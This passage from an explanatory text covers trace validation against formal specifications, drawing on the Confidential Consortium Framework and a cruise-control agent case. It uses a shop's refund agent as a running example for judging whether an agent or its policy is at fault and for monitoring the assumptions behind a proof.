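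- **A difference in step size.** The specification treated passing a token between computers as one step, whereas the program logged sending and receiving it separately.

The last two examples come from the same program, which detects when a group of computers has finished its work. The researchers had to correct two differences in step size and deal with the self-addressed message before they found a real bug, in which computers kept passing the token after they should have stopped. Thousands of traces have since passed the check. A team that judged the method by its first three mismatches would have concluded that it produced only false alarms.

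Cheng, Tang and colleagues note in *SYSMOBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for specifications written by AI, that a specification coarser than the log can fail the comparison. The shop would have this problem if its policy treated verification as one event but its log recorded the request and the answer separately. Cirstea and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a program combines steps that the specification keeps separate.

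The largest of these projects concerned Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, in which several servers maintain a shared log. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, report that a trace could fail because of bad logging, a wrong mapping or a genuine difference between program and specification, and that the checker's output didn't identify which. They usually looked at the longest stretch of the trace that matched the specification and compared the state reached there with the next line of the trace.

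One mismatch shows how to decide whether the program or the reference is at fault. The leading server records how much of the log each other server has copied. In the specification, this number stayed the same when another server rejected an update, but the program could lower it. The team provisionally changed the specification to match the program, then searched it for violations of more basic properties. The search found a sequence of 34 states that violated one. A test on the real program confirmed that the program could treat log entries as final when they weren't, so the program was at fault.

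The shop can decide in the same way whether its agent or its policy is at fault. If the agent verifies the customer before looking up the order, the shop can ask whether money could reach an impostor if the policy allowed this. It couldn't, so the policy was too strict. If the agent pays before verifying, money could reach an impostor, so the agent is at fault.

The whole project found six serious bugs in the protocol that keeps the servers' logs consistent, using trace validation, model checking, simulation and close reading of the code. Existing tests had already triggered one of the bugs, but their pass conditions were too weak to detect it. The specification also contained errors, partly because different people had written it and the program. The specification went through 107 changes, and the layer that connected it to the traces went through 88. Getting most traces to pass took about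 two months of an engineer's time, including improvements to the model checker. A second, simpler specification took about a week.

Silaş and Crăciun stress that trace checking shows only that the recorded runs are compatible with the specification, not that either the system or the specification is correct. If the shop's policy and its agent both omit verification, for example, every trace will fit the policy.

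### Testing the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also watch the agent's environment. Any proof that an agent behaves safely depends on assumptions about that environment, and if one is false, even a logically valid proof does not apply. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use the same description of the environment in a model checker, to prove a property of the agent, and in a monitor, to check whether the real environment behaves as described.

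The researchers' example is a cruise-control agent written as explicit rules, not based on a language model. It is told whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The researchers wanted to prove that once the agent has believed the situation is safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking.

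If the four facts can occur in any combination, the proof covers 4,906 states and takes about half an hour. The researchers cut this to 1,677 states and about eight minutes by assuming that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe.

Another version of the agent never overrides the driver. The model checker proves the property for this agent only under the assumptions, because without them a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. In a simulator, a driver could still cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor raised an alarm at that moment.

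The agent's program was doing what its designers intended, and the log was accurate, but the assumption about drivers was wrong. During testing, developers can correct the assumption after such an alarm and repeat the proof. After release, the system can hand control to a person or a backup. The alarm shows only that the proof no longer covers what is happening. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a broken assumption doesn't always mean danger, since a driver might press both pedals without causing a crash.

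The shop's refined refund rule relies on the same kind of assumption. It allows a retry on the assumption that a payment the service reports as failed has moved no money. A second monitor could compare each reported failure with the bank statement and raise an alarm if the payment appears there. The shop would then know that its rule no longer reliably prevented double payments, even if the agent had always followed it.

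The comparison has to use a source that doesn't share the original mistake. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes payment software whose core matched its reference on all 101 recorded traces, but the model of the software's environment had no equivalent automatic check. In one case, the model, the code and an emulator all agreed and were all wrong, and the researchers discovered this only when they tested the software against the production sandbox. If the shop tests its assumption about failed payments on an emulator its own developers wrote, the emulator may well contain the same assumption.
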